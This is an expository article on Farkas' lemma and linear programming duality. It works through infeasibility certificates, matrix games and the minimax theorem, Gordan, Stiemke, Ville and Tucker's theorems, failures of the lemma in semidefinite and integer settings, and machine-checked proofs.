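# Farkas' lemma, infeasible duals and the computation of equilibria

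## Linear systems, linear programs and matrix games

Farkas' lemma states that every system of linear inequalities either has a solution or has a short proof that no solution exists. The Hungarian mathematician Gyula Farkas published a proof of the lemma in 1902. Linear programming, which maximises or minimises a linear function under linear constraints, depends on this result. So does much of game theory, which uses proofs of the same kind to determine how much a player can guarantee in a two-player game and whether certain equilibria exist.

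A linear inequality puts a bound on a weighted sum of unknowns, as x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 4 does. Anyone who holds a solution to a list of such inequalities can convince a sceptic in moments, because the sceptic only has to substitute the numbers and compare. Someone who believes that the list has no solution seems to be much worse off. There are infinitely many points to try, and a thousand failures prove nothing about the next one. Take these three conditions:

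- x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 4
- x₁ − 3x₂ ≤ 1
- −x₁ ≤ −3

(The third is x₁ ≥ 3 with the signs reversed, so that all three point the same way.) Any two of them can hold together, since (0, 0) satisfies the first two, (3, 0) the first and third, and (3, 1) the second and third. All three together have no solution, and this can be shown without a search. If we multiply the first inequality by 3, the second by 2 and the third by 5, and add the results, every unknown on the left cancels and the right side is 12 + 2 − 15 = −1. A solution to the system would therefore make 0 ≤ −1 true.

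The numbers 3, 2 and 5 are *multipliers*, and multipliers that combine a system into an obvious contradiction form a *certificate of infeasibility*. Checking them takes only arithmetic, though they may be hard to find. By Farkas' lemma, every unsolvable system of linear inequalities has such a certificate, so in principle we can always prove that such a system has no solution as conclusively as a solution would prove the opposite.

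### Linear programs and their duals

A *linear program* adds a goal to a system of inequalities. In the form that von Stengel (2023), in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, uses, it reads:

maximise c·x subject to Ax ≤ b, x ≥ 0.

Here x is a list of n unknowns, and the *objective* c·x is the sum c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ. The matrix A has m rows, one for each constraint, so Ax ≤ b is shorthand for m inequalities. A point x that meets every constraint is *feasible*, and the program is feasible if it has a feasible point. If the objective takes arbitrarily large values at feasible points, the program is *unbounded*.

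To claim that a feasible point is optimal is again to claim that something does not exist, namely a better point. George Dantzig, the American mathematician who formulated linear programming for the US Air Force in 1947, liked to use the assignment of 70 men to 70 jobs to show how impractical it is to check every alternative. There are 70! possible assignments, more than 10¹⁰⁰. Dantzig (1981) wrote in *Reminiscences About the Origins of Linear Programming* that a computer that had examined a billion assignments every second since the big bang would still not have finished. The number of assignments is at least finite, whereas a linear program usually has a continuum of feasible points.

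Multipliers help here too. Weinberg (2025), in *COS 330*, a set of Princeton lecture notes, imagines a seller with 3 oranges, 10 bananas and 6 strawberries who can make three kinds of smoothie, at a profit of $5, $4 and $6 a litre. With x₁, x₂ and x₃ for the litres of each kind, the recipes give three constraints:

- oranges: x₁ + x₃ ≤ 3
- bananas: 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 10
- strawberries: 2x₂ + x₃ ≤ 6

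Making three litres of each of the first two kinds earns $27 and leaves one banana over. Adding five times the orange constraint to twice the strawberry constraint gives 5x₁ + 4x₂ + 7x₃ ≤ 27. The profit, 5x₁ + 4x₂ + 6x₃, cannot exceed the left-hand side because x₃ is never negative, so no plan earns more than $27, even by using the spare banana. One can read the multipliers as prices of $5 for an orange, $2 for a strawberry and nothing for a banana, which value the whole stock at $27.

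The multipliers must satisfy two conditions. First, they must be nonnegative, since multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. In the smoothie example, the multipliers 7, −1 and 5/2 produce coefficients of 5, 4 and 8.5, which seem large enough to cover the profits, and a right-hand side of 26. But 26 can't be an upper bound, because the seller already has a plan that earns 27. Second, each coefficient in the combined inequality must be at least as large as the corresponding coefficient in the objective. Adding the orange and strawberry constraints once each gives x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ ≤ 9, which is true but, as Weinberg remarks, no use as it stands for bounding the profit.

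In general, write y for the list of multipliers, one for each row of A, and yA for the combination of rows that they produce. The two rules become y ≥ 0 and yA ≥ c. Any y that obeys both yields an upper bound of b·y on the objective. Some bounds are better than others, and the best is the smallest, so the natural thing to do is to look for it:

minimise b·y subject to yA ≥ c, y ≥ 0.

Finding the tightest bound is itself a linear program, called the *dual* of the original program, which is called the *primal*. The dual of the dual is the primal.

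That the dual really does supply bounds is the theorem of *weak duality*, and its proof fits on one line. If x is feasible for the primal and y for the dual, then

c·x ≤ yAx ≤ b·y.

The first inequality holds because c ≤ yA and x ≥ 0, and the second because Ax ≤ b and y ≥ 0. So if x and y are feasible and c·x = b·y, both are optimal, because no feasible primal solution has a value above b·y and no feasible dual solution has a value below c·x. In that case y is a certificate that x is optimal.

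A pair small enough to work through by hand comes from Roughgarden (2016), in *Linear Programming Duality (Part 1)*. The primal is to maximise x₁ + x₂ subject to

- 4x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2
- x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 1

with both unknowns nonnegative. The first constraint alone shows that the objective is at most 2, since x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4x₁ + x₂. The second alone improves this to 1. To see how far a blend of the two can go, write down the dual: minimise 2y₁ + y₂ subject to

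- 4y₁ + y₂ ≥ 1
- y₁ + 2y₂ ≥ 1

again with y₁ and y₂ nonnegative. The two earlier bounds correspond to y = (1, 0) and y = (0, 1). Making both dual constraints hold with equality gives y = (1/7, 3/7), and the bound drops to 2/7 + 3/7 = 5/7. On the primal side the point x = (3/7, 2/7) uses up both constraints exactly (12/7 + 2/7 = 2 and 3/7 + 4/7 = 1), and its objective value is also 5/7. The two numbers agree, so the matter is closed. A reader who has no idea how Roughgarden found the two points can still verify that neither can be improved.

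Weak duality does not guarantee that such a matching pair exists, since the best bound could still be above the best feasible value. Strong duality, a deeper theorem, rules out this gap whenever both programs are feasible.

The same reasoning produces the dual of linear programs in other forms. An equation stays true when multiplied by a negative number, so its multiplier may have either sign. If an unknown can be negative, a larger coefficient on it doesn't always mean a larger total, so the combined inequality has to match the objective's coefficient on that unknown exactly. Both adjustments matter for games, because probabilities satisfy an equation (they sum to 1) and a payoff can be negative.

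### Matrix games

A *matrix game* is a contest between two players whose payoffs fit in a single table. The row player chooses a row of a matrix A, and the column player chooses a column without seeing the row player's choice. The column player then pays the row player the entry where the two meet; if the entry is negative, the money goes the other way. One player's gain is always the other's loss, which makes this a *zero-sum game*. The row player wants to maximise the payment and the column player to minimise it. A 2×2 example will serve for most purposes:

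| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 3 | −1 |
| **Row 2** | −2 | 1 |

In matrix notation, A = [[3, −1], [−2, 1]]. Each single row or column is a *pure strategy*. A row player who must settle on one row can guarantee at best −1, by choosing row 1, since row 2 risks a loss of 2. The column player can cap the payment at 1 by choosing column 2. No pure strategy for either player closes the gap between these two values.

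A player can randomise by using a *mixed strategy*, a probability distribution over their pure strategies. The opponent may know the probabilities but not the outcome of the draw. Let p be the row player's mixed strategy and q the column player's. The expected payment is then pAq, the average of the matrix entries, each weighted by its probability.

The row player has to choose p allowing for every q that the opponent might choose. There are infinitely many, but the expected payment against any q is a weighted average of the entries of pA, one for each column, so it is never below the smallest entry. This smallest entry is the *guaranteed payoff* of p. In the same way, the column player's largest possible expected loss from playing q is the largest entry of Aq. Both values can therefore be found by checking finitely many numbers.

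In the example, let the row player use p = (3/7, 4/7):

- against column 1, the expected payment is (3/7)·3 + (4/7)·(−2) = 9/7 − 8/7 = 1/7
- against column 2, it is (3/7)·(−1) + (4/7)·1 = −3/7 + 4/7 = 1/7

So p guarantees 1/7 whatever the opponent does. Now let the column player use q = (2/7, 5/7):

- against row 1, the expected payment is (2/7)·3 + (5/7)·(−1) = 6/7 − 5/7 = 1/7
- against row 2, it is (2/7)·(−2) + (5/7)·1 = −4/7 + 5/7 = 1/7

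So the column player can hold the row player to 1/7 by playing q. Neither player can guarantee a better result. A row strategy that guaranteed more than 1/7 would have to earn more than 1/7 against q, and none does; the same argument with the roles exchanged covers the column player. The number 1/7 is the *value* of the game, the payoff that the row player can guarantee and to which the column player can hold the row player. The game slightly favours the row player, so a column player who understood it would want to be paid 1/7 a round to take part.

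For any game and any p and q, the smallest entry of pA is at most pAq, which is at most the largest entry of Aq. This is a form of weak duality. Each strategy of one player bounds what the other can achieve, and a pair of strategies whose bounds coincide proves the value of the game. It is much less obvious that every matrix game has such a pair. John von Neumann proved this in 1928, and the result is known as the minimax theorem.

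The strategies in the example come from a method that *Game Theory, Alive*, a textbook by Anna Karlin and Yuval Peres, calls equalising payoffs. If the row player uses row 1 with probability p₁, the expected payment is 5p₁ − 2 against column 1 and 1 − 2p₁ against column 2. Setting the two equal gives p₁ = 3/7. If the column player uses column 1 with probability q₁, the corresponding equation is 4q₁ − 1 = 1 − 3q₁, which gives q₁ = 2/7.

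Equalising can give the wrong answer, though. Karlin and Peres also discuss the matrix [[2, 3], [1, 0]], which has value 2 because playing row 1 guarantees at least 2 and playing column 1 concedes at most 2. Equalising would have the row player mix the rows half and half, which guarantees only 3/2, and would give column 1 an impossible probability of 3/2. However we find the strategies, we prove the value by checking that the row player's strategy guarantees at least that amount and the column player's concedes no more.

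### The meeting of October 1947

Linear programming and game theory developed separately. By the summer of 1947 Dantzig had a model for Air Force planning and a proposed method for solving it, the simplex method, but no theory of duality. On October 3 he went to the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton to ask von Neumann for advice. Dantzig had searched the literature on the problem and found nothing, but once he had outlined it, von Neumann lectured for an hour and a half on the mathematics of linear programs. Von Neumann explained that he had recently finished a book on games with the economist Oskar Morgenstern, and was conjecturing that linear programs and games were equivalent problems. Dantzig recalled that he first heard of Farkas' lemma and duality at this meeting.

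This is one participant's memory, written down more than thirty years later, but the written record is consistent with it. Kuhn and Tucker (1958), in *John von Neumann's work in the theory of games and mathematical economics*, list an unpublished nine-page working paper by von Neumann, "Discussion of a maximum problem", from November 1947. Dantzig wrote his own proof of duality in a report dated January 5, 1948, but never published it because he considered the result von Neumann's.

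The minimax theorem follows easily from linear programming duality. Dantzig's proof, published in 1951, that duality follows from the minimax theorem needs an extra assumption. Von Stengel shows that this assumption implies Farkas' lemma, and therefore duality, almost without using the game.

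## Farkas' lemma and the other theorems of the alternative

The multipliers 3, 2 and 5 that refuted the first system above made both unknowns cancel, as they must when the unknowns can be negative. With nonnegative unknowns a leftover positive coefficient does no harm, and multipliers on equations may have either sign, so Farkas' lemma has three standard forms. In each row of this table, exactly one of the two systems has a solution:

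| | System in x | Alternative system in y |
|---|---|---|
| **Equation form** | Ax = b, x ≥ 0 | yA ≥ 0, b·y < 0 |
| **Inequality form** | Ax ≤ b, x ≥ 0 | yA ≥ 0, y ≥ 0, b·y < 0 |
| **Free form** | Ax ≤ b | yA = 0, y ≥ 0, b·y < 0 |

A statement of this type is a *theorem of the alternative*. For a small instance of the inequality form, take

- x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 4
- −x₁ − x₂ ≤ −5

with x₁ and x₂ nonnegative. Adding the two lines gives x₂ ≤ −1, which no nonnegative x₂ satisfies. In the notation of the table, y = (1, 1), yA = (0, 1) and b·y = −1.

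According to Border (2020), in *Inequalities and alternatives*, Farkas' theorem of 1902 combined equations and inequalities, Ax = b and Bx ≤ c with x ≥ 0. Dvorak and Kolmogorov (2024), in *Duality theory in linear optimization and its extensions*, credit the lemma to two of his earlier papers, written in Hungarian in 1894 and 1898. Both have Fourier's "mechanical principle" in their titles, so the lemma began in mechanics rather than in economics or planning.

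### From one form to another

It is enough to prove one form, because each turns into the others by rewriting the system.

The inequality form follows from the equation form by adding a *slack variable* to each row, a nonnegative unknown equal to the difference between the two sides. The example becomes x₁ + 2x₂ + s₁ = 4 and −x₁ − x₂ + s₂ = −5. Each slack variable sᵢ adds a column to the matrix with a 1 in row i and zeros elsewhere. The condition that y times this column be nonnegative is yᵢ ≥ 0, which is where the sign restriction on the multipliers comes from. In the example, the two equations add up to x₂ + s₁ + s₂ = −1, which is impossible for nonnegative unknowns.

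To derive the equation form from the inequality form, we can write Ax = b as Ax ≤ b and −Ax ≤ −b. The inequality form then gives nonnegative multipliers y⁺ for the first set of inequalities and y⁻ for the second, and the entries of their difference y = y⁺ − y⁻ can have either sign.

The free form follows from the inequality form if we split each unknown into a difference of two nonnegative ones, x = x⁺ − x⁻. The columns of A then appear twice, once with each sign, so the multipliers must satisfy yA ≥ 0 and −yA ≥ 0, which means yA = 0. Conversely, the inequality form follows from the free form if we list x ≥ 0 among the constraints as −x ≤ 0. The example then has four rows and the certificate (1, 1, 0, 1). The last 1 multiplies −x₂ ≤ 0, which cancels the leftover x₂ and makes the sum 0 ≤ −1.

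### The easy direction

A system and its alternative cannot both have solutions. Suppose that x solves Ax = b with x ≥ 0, and that y satisfies yA ≥ 0 and b·y < 0. Then

0 ≤ (yA)x = y(Ax) = b·y < 0,

which is absurd. For the inequality and free forms the middle equation weakens to yAx ≤ b·y, with the same result. This half of the lemma is what makes a certificate trustworthy, wherever it came from. The other half, that every unsolvable system has a certificate, takes more work.

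### Proof by elimination

The most elementary proof eliminates the unknowns one at a time. Voorneveld (2024) recounts in *Von Neumann's minimax theorem through Fourier-Motzkin elimination* that Joseph Fourier described the method for a particular problem in 1826 and that Theodore Motzkin rediscovered it in his doctoral thesis, published in 1936. The method is like eliminating unknowns from equations, except that an inequality keeps its direction only when multiplied by a positive number.

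Start with the free form, Ax ≤ b, and sort the rows by their coefficient on x₁:

- A row with a positive coefficient, divided by that coefficient, gives an upper bound on x₁ in terms of the other unknowns.
- A row with a negative coefficient gives a lower bound in the same way.
- A row with coefficient zero does not involve x₁.

For fixed values of x₂, …, xₙ, some x₁ satisfies the rows that involve it exactly when no lower bound on x₁ exceeds an upper bound. So to eliminate x₁, we keep the rows that do not involve it and replace the rest with one inequality for each pair of a lower and an upper bound, requiring the lower to be at most the upper. If all the bounds are on the same side, there are no pairs and those rows drop out, because a large enough or small enough x₁ always satisfies them. The new system has a solution exactly when the old one does.

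Each new inequality is a combination of two old ones with positive multipliers. If x₁ has a positive coefficient aᵢ₁ in row i and a negative coefficient aⱼ₁ in row j, the inequality for the pair is 1/aᵢ₁ times row i plus 1/|aⱼ₁| times row j. We then eliminate x₂, x₃, and so on in the same way. A nonnegative combination of nonnegative combinations is itself a nonnegative combination, so every row we produce is a nonnegative combination of the rows of Ax ≤ b.

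After n rounds no unknowns remain, and each row has the form 0 ≤ d for some number d. If every d is at least 0, the last system holds, and the original has a solution. So if the original has no solution, some d is negative. The multipliers y that produced this row satisfy y ≥ 0, yA = 0 and b·y = d < 0, so they form the certificate.

In the example, row 1 is x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 4, row 2 is −x₁ − x₂ ≤ −5, row 3 is −x₁ ≤ 0 and row 4 is −x₂ ≤ 0. Row 1 is the only upper bound on x₁, so we eliminate x₁ by pairing row 1 with rows 2 and 3, which gives x₂ ≤ −1 and 2x₂ ≤ 4. Row 4 stays as it is. We then eliminate x₂ by pairing row 4 with each of these two upper bounds. TheEQ pair with 2x₂ ≤ 4 gives 0 ≤ 2, which is true, and the pair with x₂ ≤ −1 gives 0 ≤ −1, which is false. The false row is the sum of rows 1, 2 and 4, so elimination gives the multipliers (1, 1, 0, 1).

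Elimination is impractical for large systems because the number of rows can grow so fast. A hundred rows that split evenly into upper and lower bounds become 2,500 after one round, and more than 1.5 million after the next if those also split evenly. But as a method of proof, elimination has an advantage over arguments that use limits, because it only requires adding, multiplying, dividing and comparing. Ball (2023), in *A Unified Theorem of the Alternative for Linear Inequalities*, points out that it therefore works over any ordered field, including the rational numbers. So a system with rational coefficients and no solution has a rational certificate, which can be multiplied by a common denominator to give a list of whole numbers.

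Mathematicians use such lists inside proofs. In one step, *The Laplacian $S_{n,n}$ conjecture is true* (2026), a graph theory paper, shows that certain systems Ax = b have no nonnegative solution. It does so with a vector of integers that meets the conditions of the equation form, so a reader can check the step just by adding and multiplying integers.

### Proof by separation

Geometry gives a second proof, this time of the equation form. The vector Ax is a weighted sum of the columns of A with weights x₁, …, xₙ. As x ranges over all nonnegative vectors, these sums fill a cone C with its tip at the origin, and Ax = b has a nonnegative solution exactly when b lies in C. If b lies outside, let z be the point of C nearest to b, and set y = z − b. Then y is a certificate:

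- If some w in C had y·w < 0, a small step from z in the direction of w would stay inside C and come closer to b. So y·w ≥ 0 for every w in C, and in particular for every column of A, which means yA ≥ 0.
- Moving along the ray through z cannot bring us closer to b either, so y·z = 0. Hence b·y = z·y − y·y = −|y|², which is negative.

With slack variables, the columns in the example are (1, −1), (2, −1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and b = (4, −5). The point of the cone nearest to b is (9/2, −9/2). Subtracting b from this point gives y = (1/2, 1/2), which is half the certificate found by adding the rows. The line y·w = 0 runs along one edge of the cone, and b lies just beyond it.

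This argument assumes that a nearest point exists, which requires the cone to be *closed*, meaning that it contains its boundary. A cone with finitely many generators is always closed. Every point in it is a nonnegative combination of linearly independent columns, and each linearly independent set of columns generates a closed cone. There are only finitely many such sets, so the whole cone is a finite union of closed cones.

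### Proof by minimal infeasibility

Von Stengel reproduces a third proof, which Conforti, Di Summa and Zambelli published in 2007. It starts from an unsolvable system Ax ≤ b and discards rows until dropping any further row would make the rest solvable. The discarded rows get the multiplier 0. The remaining system is *minimally infeasible*. The surprising claim is that it stays minimally infeasible if every ≤ is replaced by =.

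The proof changes the inequalities to equations one row at a time. Making row h an equation cannot create a solution, so we only have to check that the system is still solvable when any other row j is dropped. Before the change, some point satisfies every constraint except perhaps row j, and another satisfies every constraint except row h, whose bound it must exceed. Row h holds with equality at some point on the segment between them, and every other constraint except perhaps row j also holds there.

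The rest of the proof is ordinary linear algebra. If the equations Ax = b have no solution, some linear combination of them gives 0 = −1, so there is a y with yA = 0 and b·y = −1. It remains to show that y has no negative entries. For each row i there is a point x that satisfies every equation except that one. At this point the left side of row i must exceed bᵢ, since otherwise x would solve Ax ≤ b. We also have y(Ax − b) = 0 + 1 = 1. Only the term for row i is nonzero, so yᵢ times a positive number equals 1, and yᵢ is positive.

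In the example, row 3 (−x₁ ≤ 0) is unnecessary. The other three rows, written as equations, require x₂ = 0, x₁ = 4 and x₁ = 5 at once. Their multipliers are all 1.

### Gordan, Stiemke, Ville and Tucker

When b = 0, x = 0 always solves Ax = b, so one asks instead whether there is a nonzero solution, or one with no zero components. The table lists three theorems that answer versions of this question. Again, exactly one system in each row has a solution, and "> 0" means that every component is positive.

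| | System in x | Alternative system in y |
|---|---|---|
| **Gordan, 1873** | Ax = 0, x ≥ 0, x ≠ 0 | yA > 0 |
| **Stiemke, 1915** | Ax = 0, x > 0 | yA ≥ 0, yA ≠ 0 |
| **Ville, 1938** | Ax ≤ 0, x ≥ 0, x ≠ 0 | yA > 0, y ≥ 0 |

Gordan's theorem brings in strict inequalities. If the columns of A are arrows from the origin, either all of them point strictly to one side of some hyperplane, or some of them sum to zero with suitable positive weights. The theorem is almost thirty years older than Farkas' paper of 1902, and *A Primal-Dual Convergence Analysis of Boosting* (2011) describes it as perhaps the oldest theorem of the alternative. Gordan's original version is hard to recognise. Von Stengel remarks that these early papers contain no matrices, only equations and their unknowns, and a review of the historical study *Different motivations and goals in the historical development of the theory*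 calls Gordan's result a "disguised" transposition theorem, which Motzkin's thesis later generalised.

Stiemke's theorem characterizes when every unknown can be positive at once. Economists know it from finance, and Perng (2017) lists it under its other name, the fundamental theorem of asset pricing. Let each row of A represent an asset. One column contains the negative of each asset's price today, and each other column contains the payoffs in one possible future. A vector y with yA ≥ 0 and yA ≠ 0 is then an arbitrage, a portfolio that never costs anything and sometimes pays. If no such portfolio exists, there are positive weights on the possible futures such that every asset's price equals the weighted sum of its payoffs. Stiemke's two-page paper also reproved Gordan's theorem without citing it, although both papers appeared in *Mathematische Annalen*.

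Ville's theorem adds the requirement that y be nonnegative. Both x and y can then be scaled so that their entries sum to 1, which makes them mixed strategies in a matrix game. This gives a way to prove the minimax theorem.

Albert Tucker's theorem of 1956 has a different shape, since it is not a choice between two systems. For every matrix A there are an x and a y with

Ax = 0, x ≥ 0, yA ≥ 0, and x + yA > 0.

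Since (yA)x = y(Ax) = 0 and x and yA have no negative entries, xⱼ and (yA)ⱼ cannot both be positive. The last condition ensures that they are not both zero, so for each column j exactly one of them is positive. For example, if A has rows (1, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), Gordan's theorem gives a nonzero x, such as (1, 1, 0), and Stiemke's gives a y, such as (0, 1). Tucker's theorem gives the two together, with x + yA = (1, 1, 1), where x is positive in the first two columns and yA in the third.

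Farkas' lemma proves it quickly. If the negative of the last column of A is a nonnegative combination of the other columns, those weights together with a 1 for the last column form an x ≥ 0 with Ax = 0 and xₙ > 0. If not, the equation form gives a y such that yA ≥ 0 and the last entry of yA is positive. The same argument works for every column, and adding up all the x's and all the y's completes the proof. The statement for a single column is *Tucker's lemma*, which is essentially the extra assumption in Dantzig's derivation of duality from the minimax theorem. Farkas' lemma follows just as quickly from Tucker's lemma, applied to the matrix A with −b attached as a last column. Either the last unknown t is positive, and x/t solves Ax = b, or there is a y with yA ≥ 0 and b·y < 0.

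Perng counts 28 theorems that are equivalent to Farkas' lemma, among them these four and the minimax theorem. Von Stengel dislikes the word "equivalent", because all true theorems are logically equivalent, and prefers to ask which theorem can be used to prove which by choosing a suitable matrix. Getting from Farkas' lemma to Tucker's theorem takes the few lines above, whereas von Stengel's route from Gordan's theorem needs about a page of linear algebra to eliminate unknowns.

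### A recipe for mixed systems

There is no need to memorise the variants. Motzkin had already combined strict inequalities, weak inequalities and equations with zero right-hand sides in one theorem, and Ball's unified theorem allows any right-hand sides and covers 60 special cases. To write down the alternative of a mixed system, put the unknowns on the left, the constants on the right and every inequality in the form ≤ or <. Then:

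1. Give each constraint a multiplier. It may have either sign for an equation and must be nonnegative for an inequality.
2. Add up the left sides. The total coefficient must be 0 for each free unknown and at least 0 for each nonnegative one.
3. Add up the right sides. The total must be negative, or else it must be 0 with a positive multiplier on at least one strict inequality.

Step 3 reflects the two kinds of contradiction, 0 ≤ −1 and 0 < 0. Suppose x₁ + x₂ = 3, x₁ < 2 and x₂ ≤ 1. Multiplying these constraints by −1, 1 and 1 and adding them cancels both unknowns and gives −3 + 2 + 1 = 0 on the right. Since the second constraint is strict, the sum is 0 < 0. If the second constraint were x₁ ≤ 2, the sum would be 0 ≤ 0, and (2, 1) would be a solution.

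Gordan's theorem follows immediately. The system yA > 0 has one strict inequality for each column of A, with y free and zeros on the right. Multipliers x that give a contradiction must be nonnegative, make the coefficients cancel (Ax = 0), and include at least one positive entry. Stiemke's theorem needs one more rule, because yA ≥ 0 with yA ≠ 0 means that at least one inequality in the group is strict, without specifying which. If the right sides add up to 0, every multiplier in such a group must be positive to give a contradiction.

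Ball derives all this from the free form by scaling. If yA > 0 has a solution, a large enough multiple of it satisfies yA ≥ 1 in every component, which is a non-strict inequality. For systems with nonzero constants, an extra unknown t ≥ 1 scales the constants too.

### Where the lemma fails

The separation proof depends on a closed cone, and finitely many linear constraints on nonnegative numbers guarantee one. *Semidefinite programming* replaces nonnegative numbers with positive semidefinite matrices, and there the guarantee lapses. A symmetric 2×2 matrix X is positive semidefinite when X₁₁ ≥ 0, X₂₂ ≥ 0 and X₁₁X₂₂ ≥ X₁₂². Ask for such a matrix with

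X₁₁ = 0 and X₁₂ = 1.

No positive semidefinite matrix X satisfies both X₁₁ = 0 and X₁₂ = 1, since that would require 0·X₂₂ ≥ 1. But for any small ε > 0, the matrix [[ε, 1], [1, 1/ε]] is positive semidefinite, satisfies X₁₂ = 1 exactly and violates X₁₁ = 0 only by ε.

These near-solutions also rule out a certificate. A certificate would be a pair of multipliers y₁ and y₂ such that y₁X₁₁ + y₂X₁₂ ≥ 0 for every positive semidefinite X, while the right side y₁·0 + y₂·1 = y₂ is negative. But on the near-solutions the left side equals y₁ε + y₂, which is negative when ε is small enough, so the inequality fails. The pairs (X₁₁, X₁₂) that come from positive semidefinite matrices are the origin and all points with X₁₁ > 0. The target (0, 1) lies on the edge of this set but not in it, so no line has the set on one side and the target strictly on the other.

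Such a system is called *weakly infeasible*. Liu and Pataki (2014), in *Exact duality in semidefinite programming based on elementary reformulations*, show that it still has a short proof of infeasibility, but of a different kind. One of their examples asks for a positive semidefinite 3×3 matrix with X₁₁ = 0 and 2X₁₃ + X₂₂ = −1. A zero on the diagonal forces its row and column to be zero, so X₁₃ = 0, and then X₂₂ = −1, which is impossible. They prove that row operations and a change of basis bring every infeasible semidefinite system into a form where a similar argument works. The equations force one block of the matrix after another to zero until the last equation cannot hold. Finding this form is harder than checking it, because their algorithm needs exact solutions of auxiliary semidefinite programs and may not run in polynomial time.

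Others have used a larger set of certificates or studied a different question. *An exact duality theory for semidefinite programming based on sums of squares* (2012) gives a version of Farkas' lemma that also covers weak infeasibility, but it replaces a finite-dimensional cone of certificates with an infinite-dimensional set of polynomials. Liu and Pataki (2015), in *Exact duals and short certificates of infeasibility and weak infeasibility*, treat general cones and characterise exactly when a linear map sends a closed cone to a closed one. Their test problems are easy to settle by inspection, yet commercial and research software struggled with them. *Generalisation of Farkas' lemma beyond closedness* (2026) treats approximate and exact solvability as separate problems, the distinction on which the 2×2 example depends, and constructs solutions of either kind using an explicit convex optimisation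 problem.

The lemma fails for integer unknowns for a different reason. The equation 2x = 1 has no integer solution, but it has no Farkas certificate either, because a certificate would also rule out the real solution x = 1/2. So a proof that no integer works has to use the fact that x is an integer. This is easy for equations without sign conditions. Multiplying 2x = 1 by 1/2 gives x = 1/2, where the left side is an integer and the right side is not. In general, a rational system Ax = b either has an integer solution or has multipliers y for which yA consists of integers and b·y is not an integer.

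Inequalities are harder, but we can allow rounding as an extra step. If a combination of the rows has integer coefficients, its left side is an integer for integer x, so we can round the right side down. For example, 2x ≤ 1 gives x ≤ 1/2, which rounds to x ≤ 0, and −2x ≤ −1 gives −x ≤ −1/2, which rounds to −x ≤ −1. Adding the two rounded inequalities gives the contradiction 0 ≤ −1. Some systems need a great many rounds of this.

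Lasserre's *A discrete Farkas lemma* gives an explicit criterion using polynomials. For a single equation ax = b with positive integers a and b, a nonnegative integer solution exists exactly when zᵇ − 1 equals zᵃ − 1 times a polynomial with nonnegative coefficients. For 2x = 4 that polynomial is z² + 1, while for 2x = 1 there is none, because z² − 1 has a higher degree than z − 1. Finding the coefficients is a linear program over the reals, so the ordinary lemma applies, but the resulting certificate of infeasibility is no longer linear in b. *Certificates and relaxations for integer programming and the semi-group membership problem* (2009) contrasts the linear condition b·y < 0 with a polynomial in b that takes a negative value. The linear program can also be very large, since even for one equation the number of coefficients grows with b itself rather than with its number of digits.

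### Machine-checked proofs

Dvorak and Kolmogorov used Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof against fixed logical axioms, to verify the equation and inequality forms of Farkas' lemma, along with strong duality, over every linearly ordered field. Lean's mathematical library already contained a separation theorem for closed convex sets, which implies the lemma for the real numbers. As far as they knew, that approach does not extend to arbitrary ordered fields, so they formalised an algebraic proof by David Bartl. Bartl's version is even more general, since it allows noncommutative multiplication and infinitely many equations in finitely many unknowns.

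Bottesch, Reynaud and Thiemann had already verified both forms in the proof assistant Isabelle in 2019, as groundwork for programs that decide logical formulas containing arithmetic. In Rocq, another proof assistant, Sakaguchi formalised the equation form by Fourier–Motzkin elimination, and Allamigeon and Katz proved it as part of a larger theory of polyhedra. The later *Pursuit of Truth and Beauty in Lean 4* (2026) presents formal proofs about optimisation, grammars and matroids.

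Dvorak and Kolmogorov also proved a new extension of the lemma to infinite coefficients. In their example, a linear program plans a cheap lunch of rice and lentils on a day when the shop has no lentils. One can set the price of lentils to infinity instead of deleting them from the program or giving them an arbitrary huge price. This requires unusual arithmetic conventions, such as 0 times −∞ being −∞, and the theorem holds only under four conditions on where infinite entries may appear. Without these conditions, the easy direction can fail. For example, the inequality (−∞)x ≤ −∞ has the solution x = 1, but under these conventions y = 0 also meets every requirement for a certificate that the inequality has no solution.

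## What a feasible linear program tells you about its dual

Weak duality does not establish whether the optimal primal and dual values are equal, but Farkas' lemma does. The lemma also explains what happens when one of the programs is infeasible, a case that is easy to get wrong.

### Strong duality

Suppose that both programs are feasible. It is enough to find a feasible x and a feasible y with b·y ≤ c·x, since weak duality then forces the two values to be equal. So we look for nonnegative x and y that satisfy a single combined system:

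- Ax ≤ b
- −yA ≤ −c
- b·y − c·x ≤ 0

If this system had no solution, the inequality form of Farkas' lemma would give nonnegative multipliers: a vector r for the rows of Ax ≤ b, a vector d for the rows of −yA ≤ −c, and a single number t for the last line. In the weighted sum, x has the coefficients rA − tc and y has the coefficients tb − Ad. Both must be nonnegative, and the right side, b·r − c·d, must be negative. In other words:

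- rA ≥ tc
- Ad ≤ tb
- b·r < c·d

Suppose first that t is positive. Dividing everything by t shows that d/t is feasible for the primal and r/t for the dual. By the last line, the dual point then has a smaller value than the primal point, which contradicts weak duality.

If t = 0, the conditions become rA ≥ 0, Ad ≤ 0 and b·r < c·d, and there is nothing to divide by. This is where we need the assumption that both programs are feasible. Take any feasible x and y. Then

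b·r ≥ rAx ≥ 0 and c·d ≤ yAd ≤ 0,

so b·r ≥ c·d, another contradiction. The combined system therefore has a solution, and strong duality follows: two feasible programs have equal best values, and some x and y attain them.

Von Stengel gives this standard argument, as do Lehigh University's course notes, *Linear Programming Duality Theorem from the Theorem of the Alternative for Inequalities* (2004). When t is positive, Dvorak and Kolmogorov's Lean proof returns the points d/t and r/t instead of deriving a contradiction, because these points are feasible and satisfy b·y ≤ c·x, which is all the theorem requires.

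The combined system also turns optimisation into a search for a feasible point, so any method that solves systems of inequalities can also solve linear programs. For the small pair of programs from Roughgarden, with constraints 4x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2 and x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 1, the combined system has exactly one solution, x = (3/7, 2/7) and y = (1/7, 3/7).

If c·x = b·y, both inequalities in c·x ≤ yAx ≤ b·y must be equalities. The gap between yAx and b·y is a sum of nonnegative terms, one for each constraint, and each term is the constraint's multiplier times its slack. Since the gap is zero, every term is zero, so a constraint with slack has multiplier 0. In the same way, an unknown is 0 whenever its dual constraint has slack. These two conditions are called *complementary slackness*. In the smoothie example, the seller had a banana left over, and the price of a banana was $0. The ingredients of the third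 smoothie were worth $7 a litre against a profit of $6, and the seller made none of it.

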